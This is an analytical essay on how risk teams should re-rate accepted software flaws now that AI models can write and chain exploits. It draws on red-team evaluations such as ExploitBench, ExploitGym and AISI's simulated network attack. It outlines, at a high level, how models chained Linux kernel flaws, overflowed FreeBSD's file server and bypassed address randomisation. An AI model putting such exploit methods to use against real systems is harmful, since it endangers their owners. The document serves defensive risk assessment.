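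In their worked example, an attacker can get in by either of two routes, with exploitability 2.8 and 1.6, and must then carry out an attack with exploitability 2.1. The attacker takes the easier route, 2.8, so the path's exploitability is the smaller of 2.8 and 2.1, which is 2.1. Adding an impact of 3.6 for a serious loss of confidentiality gives 5.7.

The same method gives FIRST's example a score of 7.8, one point below FIRST's own result. The hardest step is A, whose exploitability is low mainly because it requires an account. FIRST's treatment seems better, since B has already supplied that access. But neither score would change if A became much harder to exploit, because FIRST ignores A's exploitability, and Nagaraja and Bahsi replace the final step's complexity rating with the most common rating among the steps before it.

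A map of the attack paths is probably more useful than a risk score. Nagaraja and Bahsi found that many attacks on the medical assistant passed through a few shared *choke points*, where a single defence blocks several paths. A team that has accepted sixty flaws and has time to repair three could look for the ones that the most paths depend on, regardless of their individual scores.

A graph can miss paths, though, so one that shows no path to the payroll server is weak evidence that none exists. Wang, Li and colleagues built a system of AI agents that works backwards from the attacker's goal, looking for flaws that could meet each unmet precondition. In 30 real applications it found 13 chains, nine of which let an attacker run code remotely. But on 15 applications used for testing, it found only 42 to 45 per cent of the components on paths to the goal.

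### Why chains respond so strongly to skill

Under the hardest-step rule, a path with five equally hard steps scores the same as a path with one. Probabilities behave differently. If the links are independent, meaning that success at one does not affect the chance of success at another, the probability of completing the chain is the product:

P(chain) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose a capability jump raises an attacker's chance at each link from 0.3 to 0.8:

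| Number of links | Chance at 0.3 per link | Chance at 0.8 per link | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 80% | 2.7 times |
| 2 | 9% | 64% | 7 times |
| 3 | 2.7% | 51% | 19 times |
| 4 | 0.8% | 41% | 51 times |

The gain in skill makes a single flaw less than three times as dangerous, but it makes a chain of four flaws about fifty times as dangerous. In a risk register that rates the impact at 0.8, the exposure from the chain would rise from 0.6 to 33 per cent.

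One very hard link can keep the whole chain unlikely to succeed, however easy the others become. If three links each have a 0.8 probability of success and the fourth has 0.01, the chain succeeds about 0.5 per cent of the time. Even if the first three became certain, it would succeed only 1 per cent of the time. An organisation can therefore reasonably accept several minor flaws if it has good reason to think that attackers cannot get past another obstacle in the chain.

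Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, measured what happens when such an obstacle gives way. They gave AI models 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and recorded how far each model got in up to three attempts. V8 has a *sandbox*, a barrier meant to contain an attacker who has corrupted memory inside it. The percentages compare each count with the one above it:

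| Stage | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the faulty code | 41 | 41 |
| Triggers the flaw | 24 (59%) | 37 (90%) |
| Gains useful access to memory inside the sandbox | 12 (50%) | 35 (95%) |
| Gets information or access beyond the sandbox | 0 (0%) | 21 (60%) |
| Runs code of its own choice | 0 | 18 (86%) |

These are stages in exploiting one flaw, but the same arithmetic applies. Opus 4.7 reached the sandbox barrier on 12 flaws and got past it on none, so doing better at the earlier stages would not have given it any complete exploits. Mythos Preview got past the barrier on 21 flaws and completed 18 exploits. An organisation that tracked only complete exploits would have seen a jump from 0 to 18 with no warning, although Opus 4.7 could already do much of the early work. These results are from May 2026. SecurityWeek reports that by September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra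 had scored perfectly on the test.

The number of possible chains also makes review difficult. Sixty accepted flaws form 1,770 pairs, 34,220 sets of three and 487,635 sets of four. Spending five minutes on each set of three would take one person about 2,850 hours, well over a year of full-time work. Nearly all the sets are harmless because flaws on unconnected systems can't be combined. But if one in a thousand sets of three does fit together, there are about 34 possible chains. An attacker with a 0.3 chance of success at each link would complete about one of them on average, while an attacker with a 0.8 chance would complete about seventeen.

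Organisations accept flaws one at a time, which hides how the number of possible combinations grows. A sixty-first flaw adds 1,770 possible sets of three, but its entry in the risk register has the same fields as the first flaw's.

### When links are not independent

The product formula is exact if each probability is the chance of success at that link *given success at all the earlier ones*. Analysts rarely have these conditional probabilities. If they multiply separate estimates instead, they assume the links are independent, which is often false.

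Attacker skill is one reason the links in a chain may not be independent. Suppose 30 per cent of attackers are experts who succeed at every link, and everyone else always fails. Each link then has a 30 per cent chance of success, and so does the whole chain. An analyst who multiplied the probabilities of four links would get 0.8 per cent, underestimating the risk 37 times over even before any capability jump. If each link's probability later rose from 30 to 80 per cent, the true risk would grow 2.7 times, rather than the fifty times that multiplication would predict. This is the extreme case, because a chain can never be more likely to succeed than its least likely link, and real attackers presumably fall somewhere in between.

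Neglect also makes the flaws in a chain more likely to appear on the same machine. Linux developers disclosed the byte leak in October 2024 and fixed the packet-scheduling flaw the same month, so a machine that still lacks one fix probably lacks the other.

Attackers can also try again. Five independent attempts at a link raise a 30 per cent chance of success to 83 per cent. For a chain of four such links, the chance rises from 0.8 to 48 per cent, with no gain in skill. But repetition helps only if failure was partly bad luck. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation*, ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4 five times on the same set of kernel flaws, each time starting it with a program that demonstrated the flaw. On Linux it solved an average of 41 per cent of the tasks per run, and 84 per cent at least once. On Windows it averaged 24 per cent but solved only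 35 per cent at least once. If the Windows tasks had been equally hard and the attempts independent, it would have solved about 75 per cent at least once. The model apparently could not solve most of the remaining Windows tasks however often it tried.

An attacker who cannot exploit one flaw may also switch to another. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gave models 898 real flaws and asked for a working exploit of each, with standard defences switched off. Mythos Preview broke into 226 of the targets, 69 of them through a different flaw from the one assigned. GPT-5.5 did this in 90 of its 210 successes. Usually the model had come across a more useful flaw nearby, but sometimes it concluded that the assigned flaw was unusable and searched for others. The probability that one chain succeeds can therefore greatly understate the risk to the whole system. If ten independent chains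 each succeed 0.8 per cent of the time, an attacker who tries them all has about an 8 per cent chance that at least one works.

### What AI models have managed to chain

Carlini and colleagues report nearly a dozen cases in which Mythos Preview combined two, three or sometimes four vulnerabilities into a working Linux exploit. In one, the model used the first flaw to find where the kernel was in memory, the second to read an important piece of data and the third to write to memory that the kernel had released. The researchers also gave the model 100 known Linux flaws, from which it chose 40 that looked exploitable. It tried to gain full control with these, adding other flaws where necessary, and succeeded in more than half of its attempts. The researchers do not say how many of those successes needed more than one flaw.

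The model also wrote a browser exploit that used four vulnerabilities. In another case, Anthropic's staff worked with it to extend a browser exploit into a web page that could write to the kernel of any visitor's machine. That result is alarming, but the model had human help, which it did not have with the Linux chains.

An attack on FreeBSD, another operating system, needed only one memory flaw. A 17-year-old error in its file-sharing server let a remote stranger write past the end of a block of memory. Carlini and colleagues say they might have judged the error unexploitable from the source code. Systems often place a secret value called a *canary* beside such blocks and halt if it changes, but the compiler had not added one here because of how the programmers had declared the block. FreeBSD also does not randomise its kernel's address, so the attacker did not need a separate leak to find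 it. The last obstacle was an identifier with about four billion possible values, but the server gives out most of the information needed to work it out. Mythos Preview used this information to produce an exploit that gives anyone on the internet full control of the server, and it needed no human help after the first request.

An analyst who assumed a canary was in place would have estimated a near-zero chance of that link succeeding. That estimate would have been wrong for 17 years, regardless of attackers' capabilities. The capability jump made such errors easy to discover, because a model can attempt an exploit for every flaw that people would otherwise judge by reading the code.

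In Cloudflare's trials, earlier models found many of the same bugs as Mythos Preview but usually only described them. They sometimes reasoned about the bugs better than Cloudflare had expected, but they stopped before showing whether an attacker could use them. Mythos Preview wrote a test program, ran it, studied the failure and tried again. Joining the flaws is in effect a separate step that must succeed for the attack to work, and the trials suggest that earlier models had a close to zero probability of completing it. Cloudflare doesn't publish a count of completed chains, so its account supports the claim that models have improved at this step, but not an estimate of how much.

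Tests of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, support this explanation. Jang and colleagues tested single links, such as leaking the kernel's address or overwriting a chosen piece of memory. Without a demonstration program, Opus 4.6 produced the required link in 14 of 25 Linux tasks but only 1 of 20 Windows tasks. In the test by Wang, Schiller and colleagues, the model turned 1 of 193 Linux flaws into a complete exploit. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different flaws and limits, but the model was much better at producing single links than complete exploits.

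Mythos Preview also failed to exploit any of the remote Linux flaws, even after several thousand scans, which Carlini and colleagues attribute to the kernel's layers of defence. The model found a flaw in the software that runs virtual machines, the simulated computers that cloud companies rent out. Someone inside a virtual machine could use the flaw to write to the host's memory and easily crash the host, but the model could not turn it into a working exploit. The researchers think it could conceivably serve as part of a chain. A team might accept such a flaw today and need to reconsider when a better model appears.

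Standard defences act as additional links. When Wang, Schiller and colleagues switched them on and repeated the successful attacks, Mythos Preview's total fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. (These totals exclude exploits of a flaw other than the assigned one.)

Outside researchers have since used these models to build their own exploit chains. Calif, a security research group, found two flaws in Apple's macOS in late April 2026. By 1 May, it had combined them into an attack that took full control of a new laptop with Apple's latest memory protection. Mythos Preview helped find the flaws and develop the exploit, but experienced specialists worked with it throughout, so we cannot tell from this case what the model could have done alone.

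An attempt on a later version of macOS went less well. *Calif MIE, Part I* (Suiche, 2026), a post written by the AI agent that did the work, reports that five days with the model Kimi K3 produced ways to read and write kernel memory, the classic pair for this kind of attack. But the write that should have given the agent full control made the system unstable, and the agent never completed a reliable attack.

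Attacks on a whole network need much longer chains. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, notes that even expert-level exercises test skills in isolation, while real attacks join dozens of steps across many machines. Its simulated attack on a company network has 32 steps. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), AppSec Adventures' summary of the institute's findings, reports that Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version finished in 6 of 10. If the steps were independent and equally hard, raising the success rate at each step from 96.3 to 98.4 per cent would be enough to double the rate of complete attacks. Ten attempts are too few to measure either rate precisely, but in a chain this long, a change too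 small to notice at any single step can determine whether the whole attack succeeds.

GPT-6 Astra went further in September, chaining several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control, according to SecurityWeek. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes an outside test on real software and hardware, with no planted flaws and no route laid out in advance. Astra solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges, up from 14 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39 per cent of the hard ones, up from 17 per cent. Neither model solved any in the "elite" category.

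## Defences that work by costing the attacker effort

Many accepted weaknesses sit behind a protection that an attacker could get past with enough time, patience or money. A team that accepts such a weakness assumes that nobody will go to the trouble. AI models make these protections easier to get past, some far more than others.

### Work factor

In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published a tutorial on protecting information in computers that became a standard reference for security design. One of its ideas, the *work factor*, is to compare the effort needed to defeat a protection with the resources of a likely attacker. Their example is a four-letter password, which has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. An attacker who types one every five seconds needs about 26 days to try them all, while a computer that tries a million per second needs less than half a second.

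Saltzer and Schroeder doubted that the work factor suited computers. Anyone can count password guesses, but attackers in the 1970s often got in through a mistake in the software, and nobody could say how long finding one would take. Smith (2012) notes that most analysts have since accepted the work factor, after gaining more experience with other kinds of flaw. He adds that the effort required for different attacks is often impossible to compare directly. For example, guessing an encryption key and scanning a network for a vulnerable server are both trial and error, but a week spent on one isn't equivalent to a week spent on the other.

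AI has made it possible to estimate the cost of searching for mistakes. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD for under $20,000 and found the 27-year-old flaw along with several dozen others. The run that found that flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, so the total is the better estimate of the work factor. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost roughly $10,000, and searching another project might cost much more or much less.

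A lower price also makes more targets profitable to attack. Suppose an expert charges $1,500 a day and needs 15 days to write an exploit. A criminal who expects to make $10,000 from breaking into a server would not pay $22,500 to do it. Mythos Preview's exploit for the one-byte Linux leak cost under $2,000, and at that price the same server is worth attacking.

### Friction and hard barriers

Carlini and colleagues distinguish *effort-based defences* from *hard barriers*. An effort-based defence makes an attack slow, tedious or expensive, but not impossible. A hard barrier stops an attack however much ordinary effort the attacker puts in, unless a separate flaw defeats it. The researchers think effort-based defences may become considerably weaker against attackers who use models, because models working at large scale get through tedious steps quickly.

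The FreeBSD attack included a step of this kind. The flaw left room for only 200 bytes of the attacker's data, but the attack needed more than 1,000, so Mythos Preview split it across six requests to the server. The first five stored the pieces in unused memory, and the sixth triggered them. A human expert could have done the same, but would have found it more tedious.

Selling software without its source code also slows attackers, because anyone looking for flaws must first work out from the machine instructions what the program does. Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview reconstruct plausible source code from such programs, search it for flaws, and check them against the original program. They found vulnerabilities in closed-source browsers and operating systems, as well as flaws in phone firmware that gave them full control of the device.

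Their examples of hard barriers are address randomisation and W^X, a rule that lets a program write to a piece of memory or run code from it, but not both. W^X stops attackers from simply inserting their own instructions and running them. But Mythos Preview's Linux chains got round address randomisation with a leaked address. In one case the kernel revealed one of its own addresses by design, so no memory error was needed. The FreeBSD attack got round W^X in the usual way, by running fragments of existing kernel code in a new order.

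Address randomisation does more than slow an attacker down, because a wrong guess about the position of the kernel's code will usually crash the machine. The crash ends the attempt and may alert the owner, so the attacker can't easily keep guessing. Without that penalty, randomisation would only add friction, because Linux on ordinary PC processors chooses among only about 500 positions, and a blind guess is right about once in 500 tries.

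A useful test is to imagine an attacker with ten thousand times as much patience. The size limit in FreeBSD and the missing source code would not delay this attacker for long. Address randomisation would, until the attacker found a leak. Finding a leak also takes effort, so a jump in capability indirectly weakens hard barriers too. A team that accepts a flaw because of address randomisation is assuming that attackers have no leak to combine with it, and should record that assumption.

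Hard barriers are still worth having. In the ExploitGym tests, standard defences stopped more than two-thirds of Mythos Preview's otherwise successful attacks.

### A model of capability and difficulty

A simple formula shows which weaknesses a capability jump affects most. It puts the attacker's capability and the weakness's difficulty on the same scale and makes the chance of success depend only on the gap between them:

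P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(capability − difficulty)))

The chance is 50 per cent when the two are equal. Psychologists use the same curve to relate a pupil's ability to the difficulty of a test question. A rise of one unit in capability multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by about 2.7, and a rise of four units multiplies them by about 55. The table shows what a four-unit jump does to five weaknesses:

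| Capability minus difficulty before the jump | Chance before | Chance after | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.005% | 0.25% | 0.2 |
| −4 | 2% | 50% | 48 |
| −2 | 12% | 88% | 76 |
| 0 | 50% | 98% | 48 |
| +4 | 98% | 99.97% | 2 |

The weakness at +4 was already easy to exploit, and the one at −10 is still very hard. The large changes are among the weaknesses in between, which were difficult but feasible to exploit. These are also the ones an organisation is likely to have accepted, because a 2 per cent chance looks tolerable, unlike a 98 per cent chance.

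A jump that helps attackers equally against every weakness raises every gap by the same amount, so it cannot change which weakness is most likely to be exploited. It can change the order of a risk register, which also depends on impact. Suppose attackers try every weakness once a year. A flaw at +4 with an impact of 0.3 has an exposure of 29 per cent, and a flaw at −4 with an impact of 0.8 has an exposure of 1.4 per cent. After the jump, the first flaw's exposure is 30 per cent and the second's is 40 per cent. A flaw at −10 stays at the bottom even with the maximum impact of 1.

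Weaknesses that are very hard to exploit can still matter to someone responsible for many systems. If a thousand organisations each have a flaw at −10, an attacker who tries them all can expect 0.05 successes before the jump and 2.5 after it.

Real capability gains are uneven, so they can also change which flaws are most likely to be exploited. Suppose a new model adds six units against tedious work but only one against hard barriers. The chance that a flaw protected only by tedium, at −5, is exploited rises from 0.7 to 73 per cent. For a flaw behind a hard barrier, at −3, the chance rises from 5 to 12 per cent. An organisation that had ranked the second flaw as more likely to be exploited would now be wrong.

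Nobody has measured most flaws on such a scale, so the formula is better for reasoning than for scoring. It also wrongly implies that enough capability will defeat anything, when some flaws cannot give any attacker control. ExploitGym's creators estimated that only 60 to 70 per cent of the flaws in their test would let an attacker run code, so Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) treated 65 per cent as a perfect score.

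### The FAIR method

Risk analysts already use a version of this comparison in FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk), a method that The Open Group, an industry body, publishes as a standard. The analyst estimates the attacker's *threat capability* and the protection's *resistance strength* on a shared scale from 0 to 100. An attack succeeds if capability exceeds resistance. Because both estimates are uncertain, the analyst enters them as ranges, and a computer draws values from the ranges thousands of times and counts the successes. FAIR uses "vulnerability" in another sense, to mean the resulting probability that an attack succeeds.

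The two approaches agree when resistance is fixed and attackers' capability follows a logistic distribution, which is a bell-shaped spread around an average. The share of attackers who succeed is then exactly the P in the formula above.

FAIR measures capability in percentiles of the attacker population, so a control with a resistance of 90 stops all but the top tenth. If a typical mix of attackers makes 20 attempts a year, about two succeed. If AI then improves attackers enough that the control stops only 60 per cent of them, about eight attempts a year succeed, or 24 if the number of attempts also triples because attacks take less effort.

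The percentile scale makes this change easy to miss. Attackers' scores always range from 0 to 100, however capable the attackers are as a group, so a capability gain across the whole population appears only if the analyst lowers the control's resistance rating from 90 to 60. Analysts have little reason to revisit that rating when the control itself hasn't changed.

### Attack potential and residual vulnerability

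Governments and companies use the Common Criteria, an international standard, to certify the security of products such as smartcards and operating systems. Evaluators who find a flaw work out its *attack potential*, a graded measure of what an attacker would need to exploit it. They add up points for five factors. The values below come from a guide by IPA, Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency, with the highest values for the first three factors from slides by GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure devices:

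| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under a day 0, up to a week 1, up to two weeks 2, up to a month 4, over six months 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient person 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited access 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7 |

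A total of 0 to 9 is "Basic" and 10 to 13 is "Enhanced-Basic", with higher bands above. IPA gives the example of an expert who needs up to two weeks and a modified attack tool:

2 (time) + 6 (expertise) + 0 (knowledge) + 0 (opportunity) + 4 (equipment) = 12

Products at the three lowest assurance levels have to resist attackers with Basic potential. Exploiting this flaw takes more than Basic potential, so the product passes with the flaw still in it.

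Now suppose an AI model lets somebody with no security training carry out the same attack in an afternoon, still with the modified tool:

0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 4 = 4

The product fails, and it would fail even after a much smaller change. Replacing the expert with a proficient person lowers the total to 9, which is in the Basic band.

The sum also depends on how the evaluator scores the model itself. Common Criteria's manual for evaluators, *CEM:2022*, says that expertise or equipment can substitute for time, and that the lower-scoring combination counts. A model that only selected companies can use might count as specialised or bespoke equipment, at 4 or 7 points. One that anybody can use is presumably standard equipment, at 0. The attack potential needed to exploit a flaw could therefore drop on the day a company releases a model. Keeping the strongest models private may not delay this for long.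 CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, warns in *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* that models anyone can download are catching up.

This scheme awards up to 11 points for secrecy about a product's design. If a model can reconstruct the design from the finished program, an evaluator who awarded 7 points for "sensitive" knowledge may have to remove some or all of them.

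Attack potential records several things that CVSS leaves out. A Common Criteria rating includes the time taken to find a flaw, while a CVSS 4.0 analyst need not consider how anybody found it. When an attack yields only a few bytes of a secret, such as an encryption key, the manual requires evaluators to consider how the attacker would get the rest. Sometimes the only way to be sure is to carry out the whole attack and rate what it took. An evaluator who applied this to the one-byte Linux leak would have had to ask what else an attacker could read with it.

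A *residual vulnerability* is a known weakness that stays in a certified product because exploiting it takes more than the assumed attacker has. For instance, a product certified to resist Enhanced-Basic attackers may contain flaws that a Moderate attacker could exploit. This is much like a risk acceptance, except that the certificate includes the capability assumption. The invented register entry for the byte leak listed that assumption as "None recorded".

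An assumption about attacker effort can go out of date even after it is written down. Common Criteria cautions that its point values have no mathematical proof behind them and may need adjusting for different technologies. Certificates commonly last five years, so an evaluator's estimate that an attack takes an expert two weeks could be right when the certificate is issued and badly wrong by the time it expires.

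The smartcard version of the scheme is better suited to AI in one respect, because it rates devising an attack separately from repeating it. According to GlobalPlatform, the time required can add up to 6 points for devising the attack and up to 10 for repeating it. A model can devise an attack once and write a script that anyone can run, so a protection that slows down every repetition deserves the extra points. GlobalPlatform's slides also describe the scaling of attacks as "catastrophic" for connected devices, and list multi-part attacks among the things evaluators don't really consider.

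The standard is still changing. ISO (2026) published a fourth edition of the evaluation method in May, and the committee responsible, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3 (2026), has a project on applying attack potential to products that use deep learning. Judging by its title, the project covers attacks on AI systems rather than attackers who use AI.

### Cryptographic security levels

Cryptography relies on attacker effort more explicitly than any other part of security. An encryption method has 128-bit security if the best known attack needs about 2¹²⁸ steps, which would take about ten trillion years at a billion billion steps per second. By the definitions above this is friction, since every attempt has some chance of success and enough attempts would work, but the margin is so large that it behaves like a hard barrier.

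A thousandfold gain in an attacker's speed removes about 10 bits of security, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A 128-bit key would still have about 118 bits and remain far out of reach, whereas an exploit that took three weeks of continuous work would take half an hour. An effort-based defence can survive a capability jump if its margin is big enough, but few organisations know the margin on the flaws they have accepted.

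Cryptographers also set dates for retiring methods. NIST withdrew approval for most uses of 80-bit security after 2013 and has long planned to move on from 112-bit security around 2030. These dates are based on forecasts of computing power, so users can replace a method before anyone breaks it. NIST began work on quantum-resistant encryption in 2016, when quantum computers able to break existing encryption were probably more than a decade away. Carlini and colleagues cite this work as a model for the response to AI. They also cite the competition to find a successor to SHA-2, a hash function that nobody had broken then or has broken since.

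Risk registers could borrow the idea by giving each accepted risk an expiry date tied to a forecast of attackers' abilities. The forecast would be much rougher, because cryptographers can count the steps in the best known attack, but it is still hard to estimate the effort needed to find a mistake, as it was for Saltzer and Schroeder. This difficulty affects cryptography too, since Mythos Preview found errors in widely used cryptographic software that let an attacker forge certificates or decrypt messages without trying 2¹²⁸ keys.

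### RAND's levels for model weights

RAND, an American research institute, proposed five security levels in 2024 for protecting *model weights*, the learned numbers that make up an AI model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. RAND defines each level by the attacker it should stop. Level 1 should stop roughly one capable person with several days and up to $1,000. Level 3 should stop about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider. Level 5 should stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states, with about a thousand people, several years and up to $1 billion.

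These levels state the capability assumption in people, time and money, which is clearer than a percentile. But a jump in AI capability changes what an attacker can do with the same money. Mythos Preview wrote one of its Linux exploits in half a day for less than $1,000, which is within the budget of RAND's weakest attacker. The definition of level 1 can stay the same, but meeting it now requires more protections, so a company that met it in 2024 cannot assume that it still does.

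### How large the jump was

In the Firefox test, the best-known measurement of the 2026 jump, Opus 4.6 produced 2 working exploits and Mythos Preview produced 181. The exploits used flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in the part of the browser that runs JavaScript. In 29 further attempts, Mythos Preview gained partial control of the processor but did not complete an exploit.

The numbers are weaker evidence about real browsers than they seem. The models attacked a test program that imitated part of Firefox but lacked its sandbox and other defences, and Mozilla had already fixed all the flaws. *Against credulous AI hype* points out that the successes nearly always used the same two bugs. The 181 exploits are therefore good evidence that the model can reliably exploit those two bugs, but weak evidence about its ability to exploit the other flaws.

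The same article quotes success rates of 1 per cent for Opus 4.6 and 72 per cent for Mythos Preview. The formula above converts a pair of rates like this into a rise in capability, which is the natural logarithm of the new odds divided by the old. The table does this for several tests. The Irregular results are those for GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor from the previous section. CyScenarioBench is another Irregular test, in which models carry out attacks from start to finish:

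| Test | Earlier model | Later model | Rise in units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting Firefox flaws without the sandbox | 1% (Opus 4.6) | 72% (Mythos Preview) | 5.5 |
| Causing mild crashes in open-source software | about 4% (Opus 4.6) | 8.5% (Mythos Preview) | 0.9 |
| CyScenarioBench | 16.6% (Opus 4.8) | 36.7% (Mythos 5) | 1.1 |
| Irregular's easy challenges | 14% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 63% (GPT-6 Astra) | 2.3 |
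| Irregular's hard challenges | 17% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 39% (GPT-6 Astra) | 1.1 |

The second row comes from Anthropic's tests on about 7,000 entry points in open-source projects. Opus 4.6 caused 250 to 275 crashes in the two mildest of five grades, and Mythos Preview caused 595. Mythos Preview reached the most serious grade, complete control of the program, ten times, while Opus 4.6 never did.

The same pair of models differs by 5.5 units on one test and by 0.9 on another, so no single number can describe the jump in capability. An organisation re-rating a flaw should look for a test that resembles it. Applying the Firefox figure to every entry in a register would greatly exaggerate the danger of most of them.

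Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests, mostly of exploit writing, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 per cent interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had seen no difference between the two models, partly because they looked at results for an early version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on older tests. Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, was modestly better than Mythos Preview.

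Epoch was less sure about Mythos Preview's ability to find flaws. In April, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded across 21 organisations was 142 per cent above the 2025 average, and in May it was 262 per cent above. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits to the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much money. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Its clearer advantages were fewer false alarms overall and better judgement of which flaws were serious.

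An organisation that accepted a weakness because it was hard to exploit therefore has the most reason to reassess it. There is less evidence of a sudden change in how well models find weaknesses, but earlier models were already good enough at this that assuming nobody would find one was unwise.

The ability arrived seven months ahead of trend, so without the jump it would still have arrived by about November 2026. For a team whose next annual review was due in January 2027, the review would have come too late either way. AISI noted in its evaluation of Mythos Preview that two years earlier the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks.

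In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin puts the chance that people have exaggerated the model's abilities at 50 per cent, but adds that a straight-line rise in capability can still bring a huge jump in practical effects. Under the formula, if capability rises by one unit every three months, a weakness that starts at −4 has a 2 per cent chance of being exploited at first, 5 per cent after three months, 12 per cent after six months, 50 per cent after a year and 98 per cent after two years.

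## How faster attacks shorten the time a flaw can wait

Many teams accept a flaw only for a limited time, such as 30 days or until the next upgrade. They assume no attacker will exploit it before then. *Time to exploit* is the time between a vulnerability's public disclosure and its first known use in an attack. If it shrinks while repair deadlines stay the same, attackers will exploit more flaws before teams repair them.

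### How a patch gives away the flaw

When a software maker releases a patch, it also gives attackers a clue to the flaw, which Carlini and colleagues call "a roadmap to the bug". Anyone can compare the old version of the program with the new one and see which lines changed.

One example is the Linux flaw that lets an attacker change single bits of memory. The faulty code stores a range of network addresses as a row of bits, one for each address. When a user adds an address, the code checks that it lies within the range and then rounds it down to the start of its network block. Rounding can take the address far below the start of the range, but the code rechecks only the upper limit, so it can change a bit outside the row. The obvious repair is to check the lower limit too. An attacker who notices the new check knows what the old version lacked and only has to work out how to exploit the missing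 check.

The work of turning a known flaw into a working exploit used to give defenders time. In the N-day trial, Anthropic's test on 100 known Linux flaws, Mythos Preview selected 40 and produced working exploits for more than half of them, with no human help after the first prompt. The two exploits that Carlini and colleagues describe in detail each took less than a day.

Mythos Preview's training data might have included descriptions of some of these flaws. The researchers doubt that this explains the result, because the model's exploits for previously unknown flaws were just as sophisticated.

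### A model of the race

Suppose someone has decided to attack a flaw and has the same chance of succeeding on each day that they have not yet succeeded. Statisticians call this a *constant hazard*. If the median time to exploit is m days, the chance that the attack comes before a repair on day t is:

P(attack first) = 1 − 2^(−t/m)

| Repair after | Median of 60 days | Median of 7 days | Median of 1 day |
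|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% |
| 3 days | 3% | 26% | 88% |
| 14 days | 15% | 75% | over 99.9% |
| 30 days | 29% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 60 days | 50% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |

To keep the risk the same, a team has to shorten the wait in proportion to the median. A three-day repair carries a 3 per cent risk when the median is 60 days. At a median of one day, the team would have to finish in 72 minutes to keep the risk at 3 per cent.

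A capability jump raises the risk from low-rated flaws most because teams give them the longest deadlines, often assuming they are hard to exploit. For example, a high-rated flaw with a median time to attack of 60 days has a 3 per cent chance of being attacked before a repair at three days. A low-rated flaw with a median of ten years has a 7 per cent chance of being attacked before a repair at one year, so both deadlines look reasonable. If a new AI model cuts both medians to 30 days, the chance rises to 7 per cent for the high-rated flaw and to more than 99.9 per cent for the low-rated one.

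All of this applies only to a flaw that someone chooses to attack, and attackers ignore most flaws. The security company VulnCheck keeps a list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the company added about 14 to this list for every 1,000 new CVEs in the first half of 2026. If 1.4 per cent is roughly the chance that attackers choose a given flaw, and the median time to attack is 60 days, a flaw repaired in 30 days has only a 0.4 per cent chance of being attacked before the repair. Faster attacks cannot raise that chance above 1.4 per cent unless attackers also go after more flaws, though cheaper exploits give them a reason to.

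The model also assumes a constant hazard, which understates the danger of the first few days after a patch. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* reports that, of the flaws attackers first exploited after a patch in 2023, 12 per cent were exploited within a day, 29 per cent within a week and 56 per cent within a month. A constant hazard that matched the monthly figure would give 3 per cent within a day and 17 per cent within a week.

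### What the published statistics measure

Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, publishes the best-known measure of how quickly attackers exploit flaws. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* describes it as the average time from a patch's release to the first exploitation, with attacks before the patch counted as negative. The average was 32 days in 2021 and 2022, and 5 days in 2023. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* also gives averages of 63 days for 2018, −1 day for 2024 and an estimated −7 days for 2025.

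A negative average does not mean that most attacks come before the patch. If attackers exploit one flaw 40 days before its patch and three others 2, 5 and 5 days after theirs, the average is:

(−40 + 2 + 5 + 5) / 4 = −7 days

Three of the four patches still came out before the attacks, and the median is 3.5 days after the patch.

Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, interprets the average of −7 to mean that exploitation routinely happens before a patch exists. Other Mandiant data are stronger evidence for this than the average. Attackers used 97 of the 138 exploited flaws disclosed in 2023 before a patch was available, and the three flaws that Mandiant saw exploited most often in 2025 were all zero-days. Shortening the repair deadline cannot prevent attacks that happen before a patch exists.

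The average time to exploitation can fall for several reasons. Help Net Security attributes the 2023 drop to more zero-days and faster exploitation after patches. CPO Magazine suggests that investigators may also have become better at noticing early attacks. Because the average combines all of these, defenders can learn little from it about how long a patch can wait.

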